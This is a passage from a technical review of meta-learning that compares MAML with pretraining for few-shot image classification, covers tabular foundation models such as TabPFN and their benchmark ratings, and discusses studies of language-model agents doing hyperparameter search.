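|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 60.0 | 51.9 | 1.02 |
| Abstract art | 73.4 | 66.5 | 0.79 |
| TieredImageNet | 79.1 | 69.5 | 0.77 |
| Flowers | 92.1 | 89.9 | 0.47 |
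| MiniImagenet | 72.1 | 73.2 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-FS | 75.3 | 80.9 | −0.63 |
| FC100 | 43.2 | 48.9 | −0.64 |
| Aircraft | 57.6 | 66.7 | −0.91 |
| Birds | 78.5 | 85.7 | −1.04 |

The average difference is small because large differences in both directions cancel out. Choosing the wrong method would lose about eight percentage points on textures and seven on birds. Diversity doesn't explain which method does better, because all nine datasets have low diversity.

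The result also depends on the version of MAML. Over these nine datasets, with both five and ten adaptation steps, the effect sizes average 0.24 in favour of pretraining against first-order MAML, but 0.02 in favour of MAML when the full version is used. Pretraining's lead on low-diversity data therefore comes entirely from the comparison with first-order MAML, an approximation that takes less computation.

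MAML's lead on high-diversity data is also fragile. The average of 0.105 excludes the 18 of 42 comparisons in which the methods differed by less than one percentage point, and including them reduces it to 0.03. MAML won 18 of the other 24, but many of the comparisons are not independent, since 16 of the 42 use networks of different widths on a single mixture of datasets. On Meta-Dataset, a large benchmark that combines several image datasets, pretraining scored between 75.0% and 77.5% in repeated comparisons, and MAML scored between 75.8% and 77.6%.

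Most of the networks were also small. Miranda and colleagues' ResNet-12 had 1.4 million weights, about a ninth as many as the usual version. Their experiments show that pretraining doesn't always perform better, but not how to reliably predict when it will perform worse.

### Are few-shot tests still few-shot?

Both approaches depend on a large collection of labelled images from other classes. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego argue in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) that this makes the standard tests too easy. The test classes are new to the model, but they come from the same dataset as the training classes, so the images share a style and the classes are often closely related. MiniImagenet, for instance, contains both house finches and robins. In practice, someone with only a few images of a rare condition is unlikely to have thousands of labelled images of similar conditions.

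To measure the advantage, they used eight datasets, including photographs, medical scans, musical symbols and several kinds of handwriting. They trained prototypical networks and two related methods in three ways: only on the few support images, first on other classes from the same dataset, or first on a different dataset. Compared with using the support images alone, training first on the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points, and training first on a different dataset raised it by 23.75 points. The difference, 9.66 points, is their estimate of how much the standard tests overstate a model's performance.

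The estimate depends heavily on the dataset. The advantage was only 2.02 points for MiniImagenet and 2.98 for CIFAR-FS, probably because each could supply training photographs for the other. Specialised datasets, such as musical symbols and ancient scripts, account for most of the average. The networks were also much less accurate than the best available. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, training on other Omniglot characters gave 62.3%, whereas Snell and colleagues had reached 98.8%. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues resized all images to 40×40 pixels and trained for only 4,000 episodes, so better-trained networks might show a different gap.

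Their results also show that feature reuse has limits. After the first stage of training, they fine-tuned the networks on each task's support images. When the first stage had used the same dataset, fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.37 points on average, and slightly reduced it with one image per class. When the first stage had used a different dataset, fine-tuning added 7.69 points, rising to 10.15 with ten images per class. Frozen features are enough when they already suit the new images, but otherwise fine-tuning them is worthwhile if there are enough examples to learn from.

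The study does not cover networks pretrained on huge collections of web images, which may already include thousands of pictures of the supposedly new classes. If such a network also learned from captions, it may recognise a robin given only the class name. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) avoids tests based on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, because the information in the class names would confound the results. A high score from such a model is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show how much the model learned from the support set.

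### What leads few-shot image classification in 2026?

No single method is clearly ahead, because the highest scores come from methods that use different amounts of outside information. On 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet tasks, *IPEC* (2026) reports 84.79%, *DVLA-RL* (2026) reports 81.69%, and *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (Miao, Talavera and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.71%.

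IPEC classifies images with prototypes, like the 2017 method, but improves them during testing. Using one of its networks, it scores 90.39% on tieredImageNet with one labelled image per class and 90.58% with five. Extra labelled images normally help a lot, so most of IPEC's information about the classes probably comes from somewhere other than the support set. DVLA-RL, whose final training stage is called "meta-tuning", combines images with language, so the problem with class names may apply to it.

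DAFIC, a recent system by Miao and colleagues, combines pretraining with meta-learning. During pretraining, a network learns from unlabelled photographs of the training classes by predicting the features of hidden patches. During meta-learning, it trains on 10,000 few-shot tasks and learns to match patches of a new image with patches of the support images. DAFIC also receives estimates of how far away each part of the scene is, which help it separate objects from their background. A separate model, trained on a much larger collection of images, produces these estimates.

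Miao and colleagues tested DAFIC with some of its parts removed. Without pretraining, its accuracy was 30.49%. Pretraining on ordinary photographs raised this to 69.12%, and adding the distance estimates raised it to 73.85%. Later improvements to how it adapts and matches images together added 3.86 points. However, even the simpler versions had a matching stage to train, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of training on few-shot tasks.

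Comparisons with older methods also depend on how carefully researchers train the older methods. For prototypical networks with a ResNet-12, *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites an accuracy of 59.25% on 1-shot MiniImagenet tasks, while Miao and colleagues list 62.29%. These are about 10 and 13 points above the original 49.42%, with the same classification rule. A large part of the progress since 2017 has come from better networks and training.

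### When does an outer loop help?

Tian and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining suits image classification so well because the tasks never contradict one another. A photograph of a dog has the same label in every task, so the tasks can be combined into one larger problem. Tian and colleagues don't claim that meta-learning is unnecessary elsewhere, and say MAML may still be better for reinforcement learning.

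Finn and colleagues had already tested tasks that do conflict. In one experiment, each task was to learn a sine curve from a few points, and the curves differed in height and horizontal position. The same input might need an output of 3 in one task and −3 in another, so a network trained on all the tasks together could only learn a compromise. When they fine-tuned that network on five points from a new curve, it overfitted badly. The network trained with MAML fitted the new curve after a few gradient steps. It could predict one half of the curve even when all the points came from the other half, so it had learned what the curves had in common.

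Finn and colleagues got a similar result when they trained simulated animals to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. MAML adapted within a few gradient steps, while ordinary pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights. Raghu and colleagues later found that adapting only the last layer was enough here too, and that it worked better than full MAML for choosing a running direction. So even when tasks conflict, most of the network may not need to change. The outer loop is valuable because it learns features that let the model adapt with a small change to the last layer.

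There is therefore strong evidence that models can adapt from a few examples, at least for tasks like those they were trained on. But the evidence that they need meta-learning to do it is strong only when the tasks conflict. For image classification, good features explain most of the success, and an engineer can often get them more simply by pretraining.

Her damage photographs belong to the simpler case, because the label "corrosion" means the same thing at every station. She can pretrain one network on all the old photographs, fit a logistic regression to the five new ones, and try MAML as well if the accuracy is disappointing. Estimating wear from gauge readings could be different if every station's gauge has its own calibration, because the same reading could then mean heavy wear at one station and light wear at another. A single model for all stations would predict the average of the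 two, whereas a model trained with MAML could learn to adjust to each gauge from a few readings.

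## Can one pretrained network replace the whole modelling pipeline for tables?

For a table like the 2,000 pump records, the engineer can now use a tabular foundation model instead of searching for a pipeline. This is a network already trained on a very large number of other tables. It predicts the missing labels of a new table by in-context learning, with the labelled rows as input. The engineer doesn't choose an algorithm, a loss or an update rule, and she has no hyperparameters to tune.

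Most of these models are prior-data fitted networks. Building and using one takes three steps:

1. Write a program, called the generator or prior, that produces random synthetic tables, each with one column to predict.
2. Train a transformer on these tables. For each one, show it some rows with their labels, hide the labels of the other rows, and adjust the weights so that it predicts the hidden labels better.
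3. Freeze the weights and give the network a real table.

The generator defines the task distribution. The rows with visible labels are the support set, the others are the query set, and the network's weights are the meta-parameters. The inner loop is a single pass through the network.

### Why training on invented tables works

Let $D$ be the visible rows of a table, $x^{*}$ a row whose label is hidden and $y^{*}$ that label. The network, with weights $\omega$, gives each possible label a probability $q_\omega$. Training minimises the average cross-entropy over tables from the generator:

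$$\mathcal{L}(\omega)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\omega(y^{*}\mid x^{*},D)\right]$$

Suppose a generator produces two kinds of pumping station, equally often. At reliable stations each pump has a 10% chance of failing within a month, and at unreliable ones 50%. The network receives data on two pumps that survived the month at one station and predicts whether a third pump there will fail. Out of 10,000 stations, about 4,050 reliable and 1,250 unreliable ones will have two survivors. The third pump will fail at about 405 of those reliable stations and 625 of the unreliable ones.

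The network receives identical inputs for all 5,300 of these stations, so it has to give the same answer for each. The third pump fails at 1,030 of them, or 19.4%. If the network always answers 10%, its average loss is 0.53, and if it always answers 50%, the loss is 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.49, when it answers 19.4%. The network learns this answer without being given any failure rates. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, weighting the two kinds of station by how likely the other two pumps were to survive at each.

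The same argument works for any generator. Among all generated cases with the same $D$ and $x^{*}$, let $p(y)$ be the fraction in which the hidden label is $y$. The network's average loss on those cases is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)+\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The network can't affect the first term on the right. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. So the best possible network outputs $p$, which is the Bayesian prediction under the generator:

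$$p(y^{*}\mid x^{*},D)=\int p(y^{*}\mid x^{*},\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the process that produced the table, such as "a reliable station". The integral averages the predictions of all the processes the generator could have used, weighting each by its probability given the visible rows. Nobody can calculate this integral directly for a realistic generator, so the network approximates it.

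The result depends on the generator. If the pumps at a real station fail 90% of the time, the ideal network in this example will never predict more than 50%, however many failures the data contain, because the generator never makes such a station.

### What the generator makes

Generators for tables usually use structural causal models, in which each variable is a random function of the variables that cause it. In a table of pumps, for example, age and load might determine wear, and wear might determine both vibration and failure. The table could include age and vibration but leave out wear.

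*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent generator. For each table, it draws a random graph of causes and effects and gives each variable a function from one of eight families, including small neural networks and ensembles of trees. It then turns some of the variables into columns and one into the target, and adds realistic flaws such as noisy measurements, rounded numbers and, in about a quarter of the tables, missing values. Finally, it uses a small ensemble of decision trees to predict the target, and discards the table if the trees can't reliably do better than predicting the average.

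The largest Kumo Tabular classifier trained for roughly 11,600 GPU-hours on about 138 million such tables, each with at most 100 columns and 60,000 rows.

Some developers also change what the network has to predict. In *LimiX-2*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) hide individual cells, whole columns and blocks of cells as well as the target, so the same network can fill in missing values or predict the target.

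### From a thousand rows to a million

The best-known line of these models is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs and its founders. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3.5*, list the limits of each version:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| 2.5 and 2.6 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
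| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| 3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The first version of TabPFN, from 2023, handled only classification and worked best with clean numerical data. Version 2 represented each cell separately and used attention to combine its information with that of other cells in the same row and column. Attention compares items in pairs, so doubling the number of rows quadruples the work of comparing cells within each column.

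Version 3 reduces the work by passing information within a column through a small set of learned summary points. It then condenses each row into a single list of numbers and compares rows using only these lists. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3* that it can process a million rows on one graphics processor by handling them in chunks. On the largest tables, the time needed to compare rows still grows with the square of the number of rows, but the network can store its work on the labelled rows and reuse it for later predictions.

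### Has the network taken over preprocessing?

Earlier versions of TabPFN relied on some of the same preprocessing as an ordinary pipeline. They applied quantile transforms, which reshape a column's distribution, and robust scaling, which limits the influence of extreme values. They also added columns computed by singular value decomposition (SVD), a method related to PCA. Version 3.5, released in September 2026, replaces all three steps with a richer representation of each cell.

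One new part of this representation is the value's rank among the labelled rows of its column. Suppose four vibration readings are 1, 2, 4 and 1,000. Standard scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −0.580, −0.578, −0.573 and 1.73. The first three are almost indistinguishable, but their ranks are evenly spaced. Taking the logarithm of the column would leave the ranks unchanged, so the engineer no longer has to decide whether to take it. The network also receives the scaled values, because ranks alone would hide how extreme the last reading is.

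The other new part multiplies each scaled value by a set of learned frequencies and takes the sine and cosine of each result. This can give two nearly equal values quite different representations, which helps with columns that contain many category codes.

A test by the company Neuralk-AI suggests that such encodings matter. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports how well networks predict the sign of $\sin(50x)$, which switches rapidly as $x$ changes. Four networks with sine and cosine encodings (Seldon, Kumo Tabular, TabFM and Causilo) lost 3% to 5% of the best possible accuracy compared with an easier version of the task. TabICLv2, which lacks these encodings, lost 47% and did no better than guessing. The networks differ in other ways too, so the encodings may not explain the whole gap.

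TabPFN-3.5 therefore spares the user several preprocessing choices, but its network learned only some of the replacements. People chose to use ranks and sine waves, and training sets the frequencies of the waves. The program also uses fixed rules to fill missing cells with the column's average, mark them as missing, scale the columns and average the predictions from eight rearranged copies of the table.

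Not every leading model has dropped the old transforms. Kumo Tabular averages predictions from up to 16 copies of the table, using four ways of scaling the columns. Qu and colleagues found that a more varied set of transforms improved its results. TabPFN-3.5 improved on version 3 without these transforms, but it also has a wider network and a new generator, so its scores don't show how much the new encodings contributed.

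Text and images still need separate preprocessing. When Jäger and colleagues tested the open version of TabPFN-3.5 on tables with short strings, they converted the strings to numbers with TF-IDF, a standard formula based on how often terms occur. For images, they used another pretrained network and reduced its output to 30 numbers.

The engineer's remaining work comes mostly before and after the prediction. She has to combine maintenance logs and sensor readings into one row per pump, decide what counts as a failure, and make sure that no column reveals the answer. If a failure costs 20 times as much as a visit that would prevent it, she can send a crew whenever the predicted probability of failure is above 5%, without needing a special loss for missed failures. This works only if the probabilities are accurate for her pumps, which she has to check. The free weights of TabPFN-3.5 are licensed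 for research and evaluation, so the water company would need a commercial licence to base decisions on them.

### How accurate are these networks?

The main test is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark. It has 51 real datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression, each with between 748 and 150,000 rows. The benchmark splits each dataset into training and test rows in several ways, for 816 splits in all.

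For binary classification, TabArena measures ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It uses cross-entropy for more than two classes and root mean squared error for regression.

An Elo rating, which originated in chess, combines these results. Every pair of models competes on each split, and the ratings are the numbers that best explain who won. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A beats B is

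$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

TabArena sets the rating of a standard random forest to 1,000. A narrow win counts as much as a large one. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

The table shows ratings from Jäger and colleagues' September 2026 report and from an October leaderboard that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. A dash means the ranking did not include the model.

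| Model | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular, largest version | – | 1957 |
| LimiX-2 | – | 1948 |
| TabPFN-3.5 with extra computation ("Thinking") | 1910 | – |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1859 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, best version | 1786 | – |
| TabFM, from Google | 1780 | 1781 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1626 |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 1561 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 1476 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 1411 |

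LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For two decades, methods of this kind were the strongest on most tables. RealMLP is a neural network that trains from scratch on each dataset. The pretrained networks beat both without any tuning, and they take far less time to prepare. TabPFN-3.5 typically took 1.8 seconds per 1,000 training rows, LightGBM about seven minutes and RealMLP 49 minutes. Simple tree models are still faster at making predictions. CatBoost with its standard settings takes about 0.02 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 0.44 for TabPFN-3.5.

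AutoGluon is a stronger baseline because it tunes and combines many models. It was allowed up to four hours per run, though its typical rate of 14 seconds per 1,000 rows implies that it usually finished much sooner. TabPFN-3.5 was 80 points ahead of AutoGluon's best version, and its Thinking mode won 79% of their direct comparisons. But AutoGluon 1.6 includes pretrained networks among its models, so this doesn't compare the old pipeline with the new approach. The result shows that one good network can beat a system that searches over many models, including earlier networks of the same kind.

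### Who is in first place?

In September 2026, Jäger and colleagues reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first, and Zhang and colleagues reported a rating of 1963 for LimiX-2, higher than every model they compared it with. The claims are compatible because the TabPFN-3.5 ranking did not include LimiX-2.

A model's rating also depends on which other models are in the ranking. Suppose models A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, while A beats model C 90% of the time and B beats it 70% of the time. A will have a higher rating than B, but if C is removed, their ratings will be equal. Similarly, on October 19 Kumo Tabular had a rating of 1962 and LimiX-2 had 1952, although Kumo Tabular had won only 49% of their direct comparisons. Ratings from different reports are therefore not directly comparable.

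On the shared leaderboard, LimiX-2 was well ahead of the standard TabPFN-3.5 in October. By November 16, an updated LimiX-2 had reached 1998 and Kumo Tabular 1971, according to *Seldon TFM family*. The differences at the top are small compared with the uncertainty, as Kumo Tabular's 95% interval in October ran from 1862 to 2124. The two leaders differ more clearly in speed, with Kumo Tabular making predictions about 36 times as fast as LimiX-2 on the same hardware.

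The lower ranks also change quickly. *TabICLv2* (2026) reported that its network, without any tuning, outperformed a version of TabPFN-2.5 that its developers had trained further on real tables, then tuned and ensembled. In the October ranking, both scored 1561, behind at least ten newer entries.

### Where do conventional models still win?

TabArena splits its datasets at random, which suits some uses better than others. If the engineer splits her pumps at random, most stations will have pumps in both the training and test rows, so a model can do well by learning the peculiarities of each station. To get predictions for a station the company has just bought, she should hold back entire stations (a grouped split). To predict next year's failures, she should train on earlier records and test on later ones.

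Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, built BeyondArena to cover such cases. They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, including 18 with grouped splits and 21 split by time. In June 2026, they compared three pretrained networks (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight conventional models.

The pretrained networks were the best choice for small tables with random splits. They significantly outperformed every conventional model on half the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another 20%. But they trailed on grouped data, on data split by time and on tables with more than 100,000 rows.

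Some of these weaknesses overlap. Of the datasets split by time, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. When Purucker and colleagues analysed all the properties together, only grouped splits and large size had a significant effect. The networks therefore did poorly on time-ordered data mostly because those datasets were large.

The conventional models have an advantage on grouped data because they can be tuned by holding back entire groups and keeping the settings that work best on them. A pretrained network used in the standard way has no such step. Purucker and colleagues tried only 25 settings for each conventional model, so more tuning might have increased the conventional models' lead. Several of these researchers work for Prior Labs or helped to create TabICLv2, which makes their unfavourable findings about pretrained networks more convincing.

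### What did TabPFN-3.5 fix?

Three months later, Jäger and colleagues reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena. For tables with up to 100,000 rows, it led on most kinds of data and matched the best conventional models on grouped and time-ordered data. But when they included larger tables, tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks were still best on grouped, time-ordered and large datasets.

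The result on grouped data depends on Jäger and colleagues giving TabPFN a column that BeyondArena normally removes. This column identifies the group, such as the name of the station, and BeyondArena removes it if rows in the same group can have different labels. Keeping it raised TabPFN's rating on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows from 1240 to 1288 and moved it from sixth place to first. With larger tables included, TabPFN rose from ninth to fourth.

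They argue that this is fairer because conventional models already benefit from the groups during tuning, and a practitioner would have the column anyway. They also tried giving the column to the other models and kept it wherever it helped. However, they tested this only with standard settings, so they can't rule out that tuned models would benefit too.

Other pretrained networks have the same weak points. Kumo Tabular scored 1426 on BeyondArena in October, against 1376 for TabPFN-3.5, but it ranked lowest on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Qu and colleagues trained it in three stages, first on tables of 1,024 rows, then on tables of up to about 10,000, and finally on tables of up to 60,000. The first-stage network performed about as well as the finished one on real tables with up to about 1,000 rows, and the second-stage network did so up to about 10,000. The number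 of rows a network can use well seems to depend on the size of the synthetic tables it was trained on. Width is less of a problem, since Kumo Tabular ranked first on scientific tables with thousands of columns after training on tables with at most 100.

### What happens when the new cases are different?

A grouped split is one way to test a model on unfamiliar cases. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tried three others. In the first, networks were given data on voters from most of the United States and had to predict who voted in the South. The second tested whether predictions of high lead levels in children's blood carried over between households with different levels of poverty. In the third, networks had to predict loan repayment when the proportion of people repaying was different in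 the new data.

In a test of nine networks, including four versions of TabPFN, ROC AUC was typically between 0.003 and 0.060 lower on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. The drops were largest for blood lead and smallest for voting. Networks that were better on familiar cases tended to be better on unfamiliar ones too.

The study did not include tree-based models, so it doesn't show whether pretrained networks are more fragile than the alternatives. Its comparison of networks pretrained on real and on synthetic tables is also unreliable, because it counts all the TabPFN versions as trained on real data, while Grinsztajn and colleagues state that TabPFN-3 was trained only on synthetic tables. The lesson for the engineer is to test any such network on stations whose records she has kept out of its input.

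### People now design the generator

Engineers used to make many decisions for each dataset that a few researchers now make for everyone when they design the generator. After BeyondArena exposed the weakness on grouped data, the TabPFN team changed its generator to produce tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows. It also added more realistic tables with many columns, or with columns that have many categories. The network learned to handle these cases from tables that the team chose to include.

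Changes to the data generator can matter as much as the network's design. Cheng and colleagues kept TabICLv2's architecture and changed only the generator, giving it more varied functions, more realistic class sizes and smoother regression targets. On TabArena, this raised the rating by 228 points for regression but only 12 for classification. Changing the architecture as well added another 108 points for regression and 64 for classification. They made all the generator changes at once, so it isn't clear which helped most.

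In another of Neuralk-AI's tests, the target depends on whether the number of ones in eight yes-or-no columns is odd or even. Seldon reached the best possible accuracy, 95.4%, while the largest Kumo Tabular model reached 67.4%. The two networks have nearly the same size and architecture, so this difference, too, probably comes from their generators or their training.

The researchers are in effect an outer loop, changing the generator, training a network, checking its results on real datasets and trying again. This carries the usual risk of meta-overfitting. TabPFN-3.5's new generator targets weaknesses found on BeyondArena, and Qu and colleagues measured the effect of their design changes on TabArena datasets. Good scores on those benchmarks are therefore somewhat weaker evidence about other tables than if the designers had never seen the results.

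A program might be able to design the generator, but research has so far concentrated on improving generators that people write. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) focuses on the generator rather than proposing a new network. *Mitra* (2025) mixes causal models with tree-based generators, which fit decision trees to synthetic data and then use them to label new random rows. Some other networks avoid the problem of designing a generator by learning from real tables, but real tables are far scarcer than synthetic ones, and developers have to keep the training tables separate from the benchmarks.

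Learning the generator would require an outer loop around the network's training loop, and each trial would be a whole pretraining run. Qu and colleagues' short test runs took about 36 GPU-hours each, so trying 100 generators this way would use about as much compute as fully training their medium-sized model. But they noticed that changes to the generator matter more in longer training. A search based on short runs could therefore have the same short-horizon bias as a search for learning rates, and reject generators that would have produced the best networks.

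## Can language models make the design choices?

People who write a table generator or design a new architecture draw on years of reading and can turn their ideas into code. A large language model can do something similar. Its training text includes papers, tutorials, competition write-ups and public code, which show what worked on a huge number of earlier tasks. The pump engineer can describe her table to such a model and ask for a pipeline. She can also let the model edit her training program, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. Researchers call a system that works in this second way an agent.

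A portfolio or a surrogate can only recommend options from the search space that people defined for it. A language model that writes code can propose a type of layer or a loss that nobody listed in advance.

A language model also learns from earlier tasks much less directly. Pretraining adjusts its weights to predict text, and that objective doesn't measure whether a suggested learning rate would produce a good model. Pretraining therefore falls outside the narrow definition of meta-learning that Hospedales and colleagues prefer, which requires an explicit outer objective. But the text contains the results of many earlier tasks, so the model can still learn which choices tend to work. It can also learn from results given in its input, either from past datasets or from its own trials on the current one.

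### Choosing models from a description

El Hili, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection*, tested this on 22 datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a short description of each dataset, including the number of rows, the column types and the range of the target, and asked it to propose ten models with all their hyperparameters. Each model had to be either a small neural network or one of three kinds of tree ensemble. A program then trained the models and combined their predictions.

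In one version, the language model also received descriptions of past datasets, along with settings that long HEBO searches had found to work well on them. The score is the percentage of competition entries that the result would have beaten.

| Source of the models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Extensive search, far more than ten models | 77.7 |
| Language model with past results | 72.7 |
| Language model with the description only | 70.4 |
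| Random picks from the good past settings | 70.0 |
| Best search method limited to ten models | 65.7 |

Past results helped on 16 of the 22 datasets. They seriously hurt performance on one, a set of car tests with 4,209 rows and 376 columns, where the score fell from 36.4 to 17.8. The language model's general knowledge alone helped about as much as a list of settings that had worked before, which an engineer could use without a language model. Using both added only two or three points.

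The search baseline, HEBO, is weak because it begins with random trials and would have had little chance to learn within ten. The language model may also have recognised some of the competitions, since the paper's sample description includes the competition's name. However, a separate experiment rules out memory as the whole explanation. El Hili and colleagues generated random classification problems and asked language models of four sizes to choose the regularisation strength for each. The largest, with 72 billion weights, chose better when given more solved examples, up to 100, while the smaller ones showed little or no consistent improvement. The largest also did better than both the average of the past answers and a simple model trained on them.

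Language models also do well when they can run a few trials. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took 30 tasks from published research code and allowed five trials on each, with a fixed set of hyperparameters to change. A score of 0 means performance equal to that of the starting settings, and 1 means performance equal to the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation, scored −0.113. Four small open models, with 2 to 14 billion weights, scored close to zero.

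The scoring exaggerates this lead because it uses the result of the fifth trial even if an earlier one was better. Random search is therefore scored on one random setting. TPE also has almost nothing to learn from after so few trials. The agents did use the results of earlier trials, though, since they performed worse when Huai and colleagues withheld them. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a system that ran many experiments on language-model pretraining reached a validation loss 22% lower than a single attempt by the same language model.

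### A 24-hour search

Prior knowledge should matter less when a search can run hundreds of trials. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tests this on *autoresearch*, Andrej Karpathy's program in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. The model has about 50 million weights, and each trial trains it for five minutes. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, so lower is better. The original settings score about 0.991.

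The study compared nine methods. Four were conventional: random search, CMA-ES (an evolution strategy), and TPE and SMAC (both forms of Bayesian optimisation). Four relied on a language model: two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation, and two agents. One agent could change only the same 14 hyperparameters as the conventional methods, while the other could rewrite the training code.

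The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES keeps a running estimate of where good settings lie and how widely to search around them. On 30% of trials, Centaur gives this estimate to the language model, which can replace the setting that CMA-ES proposed. CMA-ES updates its estimate from the result either way.

Each method had 24 hours of training time and ran three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average best score, its standard deviation across the three runs, and the share of trials that crashed because the model needed too much memory. Qwen 27B is an open language model with 27 billion weights.

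| Method | Best score | Spread | Memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO (closer to the original), Qwen 27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
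| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with 14 hyperparameters, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 tied with TPE, although Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even with this model, editing code narrows the gap to the best conventional methods without closing it. The gap is only 0.0002, and with three runs each and spreads this large, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.002. The hybrid with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice what chance would typically produce, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The clearest result is that the agent limited to 14 hyperparameters hardly improved on the original settings. However, Ferreira and colleagues tested that agent only with Qwen and a small Gemini model, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

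They attribute much of the difference between methods to trials that ran out of memory. TPE and CMA-ES soon learned to avoid settings that needed too much memory, but LLAMBO crashed nearly as often as random search, although its input included the earlier crashes. Each crash took less than 30 seconds, however, so crashes used little of the budget, and random search still completed about 250 trials, compared with about 280 for TPE. The crash rate is therefore probably more a sign of how well a method learns from its trials than a direct cause of its score. Avoiding crashes wasn't enough either. The 14-hyperparameter agent almost never crashed, but it changed the settings so little from one trial to the next that it never got far from where it started. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes similar behaviour over hundreds of experiments,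 including long plateaus, anchoring and greater caution after failures.

Centaur combines the optimizer's record of the trials with the language model's knowledge of neural networks. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and an attention pattern that needed a lot of memory. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose a pattern that needed less memory, which led to a new best score. But in the run that included this trial, the language model made 32% of the proposals and only 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to improve the best score than those of CMA-ES.

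Results got worse when the language model proposed more of the settings. When Qwen 27B proposed 80%, the score was 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone. A model with only 0.8 billion weights scored 0.9744 when it proposed 10%, almost as good as Opus 4.6 at 30%. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving an agent a Bayesian surrogate because a written list of past trials doesn't give a reliable estimate of uncertainty.

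### What changes with newer models and more freedom?

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) later tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same training program. This time, each search had to improve one of nine measures of efficiency, such as model size or training time, while keeping the score below 1.05 bits per byte. The agents could rewrite the program, while TPE could change only preset hyperparameters. Each search could run up to 100 experiments of about ten minutes each.

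The table compares TPE with the simplest agent system, which makes one change at a time and keeps each change that helps. Lower values are better throughout.

| Measure | Original program | TPE | Simple agent, Opus 5 | Simple agent, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Training text (millions of tokens) | 399 | 388 | 152 | 224 |
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 330 |
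| Memory per request (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 | 362 |

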